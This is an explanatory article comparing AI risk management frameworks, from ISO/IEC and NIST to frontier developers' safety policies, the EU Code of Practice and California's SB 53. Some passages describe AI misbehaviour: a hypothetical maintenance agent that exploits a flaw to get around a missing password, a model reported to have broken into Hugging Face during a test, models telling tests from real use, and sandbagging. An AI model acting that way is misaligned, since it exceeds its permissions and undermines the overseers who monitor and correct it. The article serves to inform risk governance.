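# How AI risk management frameworks cover several kinds of risk, compared with nuclear power, aviation and other high-hazard industries

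## The kinds of AI risk and the steps of managing them

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, judging how serious that harm would be, and reducing it. The companies that build AI systems do much of this work, and the businesses that use the systems, outside testers and regulators do the rest. Engineers first developed many of the methods for aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, where one failure can kill many people. Standards bodies have written these methods down in a form that suits almost any product.

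General-purpose AI does not fit that form well. The term covers models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as large language models, which produce text and computer code, and the agents that developers build on them, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike an aircraft, which has one purpose, a language model may draft a letter, advise a patient and help someone break into a bank's computers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems and predate general-purpose AI. Anyone managing the risks of such a model has to consider criminal use, malfunctions and slow changes in society at the same time.

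### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines both terms for people who write product standards. It was published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

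A high-voltage cable is a hazard whether or not anyone is near it. The risk depends on how many people come close, how often the insulation fails, whether someone who touches the wire can get free, and how bad the injury is. In the simplest case, the "combination" of probability and severity is their product. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A fault that does $100,000 of damage every year has the same expected loss, but few people would treat the two alike. The word "combination" is broad enough to allow for that difference.

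ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. Because the standard concerns risks that organisations face, the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO is drafting a new edition, but the 2018 text is still in force.

The choice between the two definitions determines whose losses count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses the example of a model that produces fake sexual images of real people to show how a product can harm people who neither made nor bought it. Under the safety definition, injury to the victims' health is always part of the risk, whereas under the organisational definition it is part of the risk only if it affects something the company is trying to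 achieve, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping a promise to do no harm. A company that insures itself against those lawsuits has dealt with its own risk without making the victims any safer. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for this kind of reason, and they do not count transferring risk to others as mitigation.

But the safety definition also has a gap. It covers harm to health, property and the environment, which does not obviously include losing a job or becoming less able to exercise judgement. Bengio and colleagues keep the safety formula, which combines the probability and severity of harm, but also apply it to jobs and human autonomy. This makes their meaning of "harm" much broader than a product engineer's.

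### Misuse, accidents and societal harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Plainer names are misuse, accidents and societal harm.

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of AI. Examples include fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images, political manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In product safety, the word has a milder sense. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted, such as a toddler chewing a battery. ISO/IEC mention children and elderly people as users to keep in mind. An engineer who has planned for this kind of misuse still has to plan for deliberate attacks.

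An accident is harm that no person intended, caused by an AI system that fails or acts against the wishes of its developers or users. Ordinary accidents come from invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. The most extreme kind is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

Societal harm builds up through the wide use of AI, even when the tools work as designed and nobody using them means harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss two examples at length, jobs and human autonomy. Evidence up to the end of 2025 showed no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. On autonomy, early studies suggested that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

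Analysts at first worked mostly with two categories of AI risk, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added "structure", meaning the incentives and pressures around the people who build and use a technology. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in its summary of the essay, gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence or the contest between states in cyberspace, which may happen without malicious intent or a malfunction.

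A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that the headings overlap. If a company rushes a model to market because a rival is about to release one, and the model then fails, the failure is an accident with a structural cause. Bengio and colleagues discuss such competitive pressure as an obstacle to risk management but do not list it among the systemic risks, so their heading is narrower than the 2019 heading "structure". They also leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition of their survey covered.

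"Systemic risk" has two meanings in this field. In the survey by Bengio and colleagues, it means risk that results from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, which is roughly societal harm. In the European Union's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk of any kind that is specific to the most capable models. A terrorist attack that such a model made possible would count as systemic risk under the Act and as malicious use in the survey.

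### The steps of risk management

Standards divide the process in slightly different ways. Ziosi and colleagues find five steps that recur: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

During planning, the organisation decides what the system is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. It has to set the risk limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose a limit that the system already meets. A safety goal might be that no single failure should cause loss of life. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them.

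In the identification step, analysts look for what could go wrong. They list the hazards, the events that could set them off, the protections already in place and the likely consequences, and record them in a risk register. Some work forward by asking "what if?" about each part of the system, while others start from a disaster and work back to its causes. Past incidents help less with AI than with aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention.

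Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk. For AI, the main evidence comes from tests of what a model can do. This is a weakness because a test may show, for example, that a model can write working malware, but not how often people will use it, against whom or with what success.

In evaluation, the organisation compares its risk estimates with the limits from the planning step. ISO/IEC define a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A system can therefore be safe and still carry some risk, and whether it counts as safe can change as society's values change.

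Mitigation reduces any risk that is above the limit. ISO/IEC's order of priority is to change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, then add guards, then give users information. Design comes first because a safer design tends to stay safe, while guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. The analysts then estimate the risk again and repeat the process until the risk is tolerable or the organisation gives up the product. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue throughout all five steps.

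Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and it is never zero. If a guard stops nine out of ten of the $10 million faults in the earlier example, the expected loss falls from $100,000 a year to $10,000. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the guard's success rate is known. Engineers have decades of records for pressure valves, but many AI safeguards are a few years old at most, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence for their effectiveness as severely limited.

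Some AI developers instead measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which is often an earlier model or a competitor's. But the baseline shifts as new models are released. If every new model carries 10% more risk than the one before, each release looks like a small step, yet after eight releases the risk has more than doubled.

### One model, three kinds of risk

A single AI ability, such as finding flaws in software, can lead to all three kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others they had not planted.

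Suppose a company is about to release a model with this skill. One risk is misuse, such as a criminal using the model to break into a hospital's records and hold them to ransom. Another is an accident. A business could assign the model to routine maintenance as an agent, and the agent, blocked by a missing password, could exploit a flaw to get around the obstacle and bring down a system that nobody had asked it to touch. A third risk doesn't come from any particular user or failure. If thousands of people have such a model, flaws may come to light faster than hospitals and power companies can repair them, which would shift the balance between attackers and defenders everywhere.

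The five steps apply to each case, but they lead to different questions.

| Step | Misuse: the criminal | Accident: the agent | Societal harm: the shifting balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which attackers matter, and how much skill and money do they have? | Which systems may the agent touch, and with what permissions? | Whose security counts: customers' only, or everyone's? |
| Identification | Which stages of an attack does the model make easier? | How could the agent overstep its task? | Where could discovery outrun repair? |
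| Analysis | How many more attacks would succeed than without the model, and at what cost to victims? | How often does the agent overstep in trials, and how bad would that be on a live network? | How fast do flaws come to light, how fast do organisations repair them, and who reaches them first? |
| Evaluation | Is the added damage within the limit? | Is the failure rate low enough for this use? | Who is entitled to accept a worse balance on behalf of society? |
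| Mitigation | Vet users, block malicious requests, close suspect accounts | Narrow the permissions, require human approval for risky actions | Give defenders early access, pay for repairs, replace old code |

The cases differ most at the analysis step. For the criminal, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. The analysts pick a typical attack, such as ransomware against small firms, and split it into stages. They estimate how often each stage succeeds without AI, use test results to judge how much AI raises the success rate, and combine the stages into an overall figure. For the agent, a developer can run thousands of trials on a copy of a network and count the failures. The count may be too low, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

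The shifting balance between attackers and defenders can't be tested this way. It depends on who gets access to the models, on research funding and on how quickly other organisations act, and the developer controls little of this. Defenders in critical sectors are also at a disadvantage because, unlike attackers, they need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it. Bengio and colleagues left open which side would gain more. They discuss the question in their chapter on cyberattacks, under malicious use, even though conflict in cyberspace was one of the original examples of a risk that the categories of misuse and accidents fail to capture. A team that based its checklist on their headings could easily include cyberattacks but overlook the change in the balance.

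Mitigation poses a different difficulty because the safeguards interfere with one another. If the company makes its model refuse every request about software flaws, it obstructs both the criminal and the hospital's own engineers, who want to find the flaw first. ISO/IEC warn standard-writers more generally that a measure against one risk should not produce another that is intolerable.

### Four views

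People who accept these points still disagree about how to manage such different risks together. Some would concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, as most leading AI developers do in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Others would run every risk, large or small, through one process. A third group would copy the methods of nuclear power and aviation, industries with long experience of keeping disasters rare. Supporters of a portfolio approach would manage all the risks as a whole, considering their total and how they affect one another.

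Much of the disagreement is about whether a ransomware attack on a hospital, a network crash and the disappearance of a profession can be measured on one scale, and whether the same safeguards work against all three. It is also about whether AI is enough like a reactor or an aircraft for the methods of those industries to transfer.

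## Frameworks that concentrate on a few catastrophic risks

Most leading AI developers reserve their strictest rules for a few risks, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. They argue that ordinary risk management handles these risks badly, not that other harms are unimportant. A company can fix a chatbot that gives poor tax advice once users complain, but fixing a model after it has helped someone release an engineered virus is too late. However, if the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, its developer could have tested for that ability beforehand and restricted or withheld the model.

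The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes four features of the risks that suit this kind of framework. First, the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already allows. Second, the harm is severe and large, with many victims or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Third, there is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely. Fourth, the damage could be instant or irreversible. An attack that shuts down a country's power stations would qualify, but a slow decline in people's critical thinking would not, however far it went. The Forum adds that countries generally agree about the extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI.

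*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers harms from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks) that are serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. It groups the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes are both kinds of accident, but in the paper's terms a misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want, while a system that makes a mistake does not know its output will do harm.

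Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because in both cases an intelligent adversary, either a hostile user or the AI system itself, may be working against the safeguards. They leave mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release. They leave structural risks, which no developer could prevent just by changing its own system, to new norms and institutions.

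Mistakes and misalignment can be hard to tell apart in practice. When the maintenance agent gets around a missing password and brings down a network, it has made a mistake if it treated the workaround as permitted, but it is misaligned if it had registered that its developer would object. An engineer who sees only the outage may not be able to tell which happened.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stresses how much developers can do about the risks at the top of the list. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can inspect the model's internal workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A developer has far less influence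 over how many copywriters lose their jobs, because if it withdrew its model, their employers could buy another developer's.

### From a risk domain to a decision

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks in late 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The result is an "if-then" commitment, in which the developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability. This lets a company plan for dangers that don't exist yet without adopting the safeguards before they are needed.

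OpenAI's handling of cyberattacks shows how the commitment works. The first step is to choose the risk domains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself met all five criteria. The requirement that a danger be measurable excludes grave dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI put several such dangers, including AI systems that copy themselves and systems that deliberately underperform in tests, into a second group for further research.

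Analysts decide what to test using threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. They apply the usual forward and backward searches to an attacker's plans, for example by asking which tasks in a cyberattack on the financial system would need a model's help.

The second step is to set the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, describes three similar tiers. A model in the lowest tier helps with known methods of attack. In the middle tier, it removes a bottleneck for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on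 reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI then evaluates its models, starting with automated tests that can be run on many of them. These tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also brings in expert testers and outside evaluators. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later get more out of the model with better tools. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

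That happened in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Further tests supported this concern, and by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

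The finding triggered the fourth step, applying safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token, the small unit of text that models read and write, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. Few companies would accept that much extra computing for every kind of harm, which is a practical reason to keep the list of catastrophic risks short.

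The pause also came about because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. Nobody was monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. An if-then commitment depends on someone noticing that its condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) faced a milder form of this problem in February, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

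The last step is to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Capability thresholds don't settle this, so the frameworks need a second standard, which they word loosely. In the examples quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more detailed. In it, Anthropic separately defends eight claims about the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can see where the argument is weakest, but they can't combine these verbal estimates into a probability and compare it with a limit,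 as a nuclear regulator might do with numerical ones.

### What the frameworks cover

Developers agree more on the general outline of the list than on the specific risks it includes. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and some have changed since. Two smaller lists, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, include harms that the larger developers leave out.

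| Framework | Misuse | Loss of control and automated research | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | None |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Loss of control | None |
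| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Misalignment; automated AI research | None |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | None | Discrimination at scale |
| Cohere, 2025 | Malware; child sexual exploitation | None | Harm in ordinary use, such as discriminatory results or insecure code |

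Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they treat cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for them, although OpenAI's first Critical finding was for cyberattacks. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

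AI companies have both added manipulation to their frameworks and removed it. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It moved the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. By 2026 OpenAI had included manipulation again, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to satisfy the European Union's Code of Practice and Californian law. OpenAI still has no tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release would deal with much of the risk better than testing before release.

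Each company's view of what belonged in a framework changed, as did regulators' requirements in OpenAI's case. The evidence on manipulation did not reverse twice in just over a year, so it does not look as if the companies were steadily applying agreed criteria. Meta's 2025 framework was narrower still, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

The OpenAI entries may soon be out of date. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Most of the text then dated from December 2023, before OpenAI had models like Astra. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safeguards it uses during training.

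### How firmly the developers commit themselves

The biggest recent change to Anthropic's promises was in how firm they are, more than in what they cover. Under its earlier policy, the company promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list on its own.

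Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops to install safeguards while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development, if necessary, when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It has also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals against which it will grade itself.

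This weakens the original argument for a narrow scope, which was that developers should take charge of catastrophic risks because, unlike job losses, these were within their control. Anthropic's reasoning implies that one developer can control the risk from its own model but not the total risk, and the same is true of job losses. A company that keeps its own model from helping a would-be poisoner has at least removed one source of help, but this makes catastrophic risks different from job losses only in degree.

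In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

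The choice of baseline can also weaken a promise. A shifting baseline allows risk to rise gradually, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Fixing the baseline to a date avoids this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological or chemical weapon with the help that tools available in 2021 would give. Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. But the Forum thinks a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

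In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The team gave its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

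Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so known methods could close much of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practice scored only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods needed there do not exist yet.

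Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already thought of. This matters for frameworks that cover only a few risks, because a short list is safe only if someone keeps checking what it leaves out. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they should have set measurable limits. The frameworks were weak even on loss of control, which many of them treated as a central risk. Companies tended to describe research plans for it instead of safeguards.

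There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. Their criteria came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the rating, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose marks for it. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second document. But the criticism about vague limits doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check it against the wording that the Frontier Model Forum quotes.

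### A narrow scope in law

California has written the narrow approach into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

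However large the incident is, it must also involve the model doing one of three things. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

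The words "single incident" exclude many large harms. If criminals used a model to cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it came from many separate frauds. A gradual loss of jobs would also fall outside the definition, however large it grew.

Within those limits, 50 casualties is a low threshold by the standards of the field. Definitions vary enough that two developers can both promise to prevent "catastrophes" and mean very different events. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition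 in a separate document.

The Act allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise only to "consider" a pause, and the Act gives developers some reason to word their commitments this loosely.

### Harms left outside

None of the six frameworks in the table has a threshold for mass surveillance or for fake sexual images of adults. Critics of the narrow approach object that both are happening now, whereas the catastrophes on the list are mostly still to come. The Forum's four features help explain the omission. A fake image can do lasting damage to the person it shows, but each image has only one victim or a few. Surveillance can affect millions of people, but it builds up gradually and a government could in principle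 stop it. Criteria based on sudden, large events will exclude both, even if the total harm is great.

Developers reply that a frontier safety framework is only one of their sets of rules. Anthropic, for example, says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and assigns them to its usage policy, which restricts what customers may do, and to its research on societal impacts. Legislation also covers some of these risks. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and required online platforms to remove them on request. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases.

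The reply is stronger for the images than for surveillance. A fake image has an identifiable victim, and often an offender whom the police can find or a platform that can remove it. A state that uses a language model to search its citizens' messages may not be breaking its own laws, and a foreign company's usage policy may be the only rule against it. Usage policies are also weaker than frameworks. A company can enforce them while it runs the model on its own computers, but can do little to enforce them once it has published the model for anyone to download. And they usually lack the features that make a framework effective: a test before release, a threshold, and a stated point at which the company will withhold the model.

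## Frameworks that put every kind of risk through one process

A short list of catastrophic risks covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. Supporters of a broader approach argue that nobody can draw up the right list for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows in advance how people will use it. They would specify the steps an organisation must follow and leave the list of risks open. The organisation would then apply the same steps to any harm that came to light, from help with a biological weapon to bias in hiring.

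Developers trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but that training works less well in very long conversations, which developers had not expected people to have. Some users have since reported damage to their mental and physical health. A team that listed only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks would have had no reason to look for these harms.

Another argument for a common process is that no single company sees all the risks. The developer often doesn't know how its customers will use a model, and a customer may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. If both follow the same process, each can look for the harms visible from its position.

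### The NIST framework

The best-known framework of this kind is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released in January 2023. It is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design, develop or use AI.

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these into 72 outcomes. The four functions include roughly the same activities as the usual five steps of risk management, but with more emphasis on how the organisation runs itself.

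Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. Under "govern", its managers decide who is responsible for the system, keep an inventory of the AI they use, and plan what to do if the supplier's model fails. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.

Under "map", staff record what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what its known limits are, such as a tendency to invent facts. They estimate the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad, on patients, staff and society. By the end of this function, the hospital should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system.

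Under "measure", the hospital tests the system in conditions like those on its wards, starting with the most significant risks. This function covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, so the same team might check how often summaries omit an allergy and whether they are less accurate for patients who speak little English. People who did not build the system should take part in the testing. If the hospital cannot measure a risk, it has to record the risk as unmeasured.

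Under "manage", the hospital ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each one. It might require a doctor to check every summary, and it needs a way to switch the system off.

An organisation can select the outcomes that suit it, because NIST does not intend them as a checklist. Once its governance is in place, the organisation can carry out the functions in any order.

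NIST also leaves users to decide how much risk is too much. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Where the law or an industry's rules do not set a limit, the organisation sets its own. This makes sense because an error rate that is harmless in a tool for recommending films could be deadly in one that reads X-rays. But two hospitals could measure the same error rate in the same system and both follow the framework, yet one could adopt the system and the other reject it.

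The hospital would also be setting a limit on a risk that falls mainly on its patients. NIST's idea of harm includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, but its idea of tolerance is much closer to the organisational view of risk in ISO 31000.

NIST sets one general limit by advising organisations to stop development and deployment safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and to resume only when they can manage the risks sufficiently. It sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic" or "sufficiently", so a developer that trusts its own safeguards can continue.

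### Lists that supplement the process

In July 2024, NIST released a profile, or supplement, for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. As a starting point for an otherwise open process, the profile names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests about 200 actions for dealing with them.

Four of the twelve risks mainly concern misuse or harmful content: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, weak information security, violent or hateful material, and obscene or abusive material. Others look more like accidents, such as invented facts, leaks of private data and faults in components from outside suppliers. The rest are harmful bias, environmental impact, damage to the reliability of public information, infringement of intellectual property, and unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, such as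 overreliance. The profile lists the risks alphabetically, not by severity.

The twelve risks in NIST's profile do not include loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence at the time and left out speculative dangers from more advanced systems. A company that relied on the profile would have a much longer list of risks than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but would overlook one of the risks that worry those developers most.

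Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have addressed this gap in another profile of the NIST framework, written for developers of general-purpose AI. It keeps the four functions but asks developers to check whether a model could have catastrophic effects, set limits that rule out unacceptable risks, and track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. This makes it a partial compromise between the broad and narrow approaches, although it is also voluntary.

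NIST is revising the main framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This request shows that what counts as a risk is partly a political choice, even in a framework that leaves the list of risks open. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the *SI Risk Management Framework*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI of every kind. The draft keeps the same four functions, and the 2023 version remains current until NIST completes the new one.

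### International standards and China's framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets a company build a single process for every kind of AI risk into its ordinary management. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation has to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, which they cannot do for the NIST framework. The certificate applies to the company's management system and does not show that any particular model is safe.

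ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to apply the general risk management process in ISO 31000 to AI, from the design of a system to its retirement. It is guidance, so companies cannot get a certificate for following it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, sorts risks by where they arise. The first group comes from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model or its training data. The second comes from its use, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. The third covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs. These groups do not depend on intent, so a deliberate attack and an accidental failure can fall under the same heading. The committee also proposes grading risks by a system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it.

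### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has combined an open search for risks with a fixed list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act for models with "systemic risk", a term the Act does not limit to societal harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

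Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the steps. The open search is part of the identification step and starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples the company has to draw on include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to economic security and democratic processes, concentration of power, and fake sexual images made without consent. They also cover animal welfare, under "non-human welfare".

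The company then narrows the list to systemic risks, which must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The company also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, along with possible sources of the risk, such as the model's skills, its tendency to deceive or the number of people using it.

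This filter makes the search narrower than the examples suggest. Someone can make a fake sexual image with a fairly weak model, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk, whatever its own search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list closely resembles those in the developers' frameworks. Surveillance and discrimination, which critics of those frameworks want on the list, are still left to each signatory's own search.

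### A cyberattack and a loss of jobs

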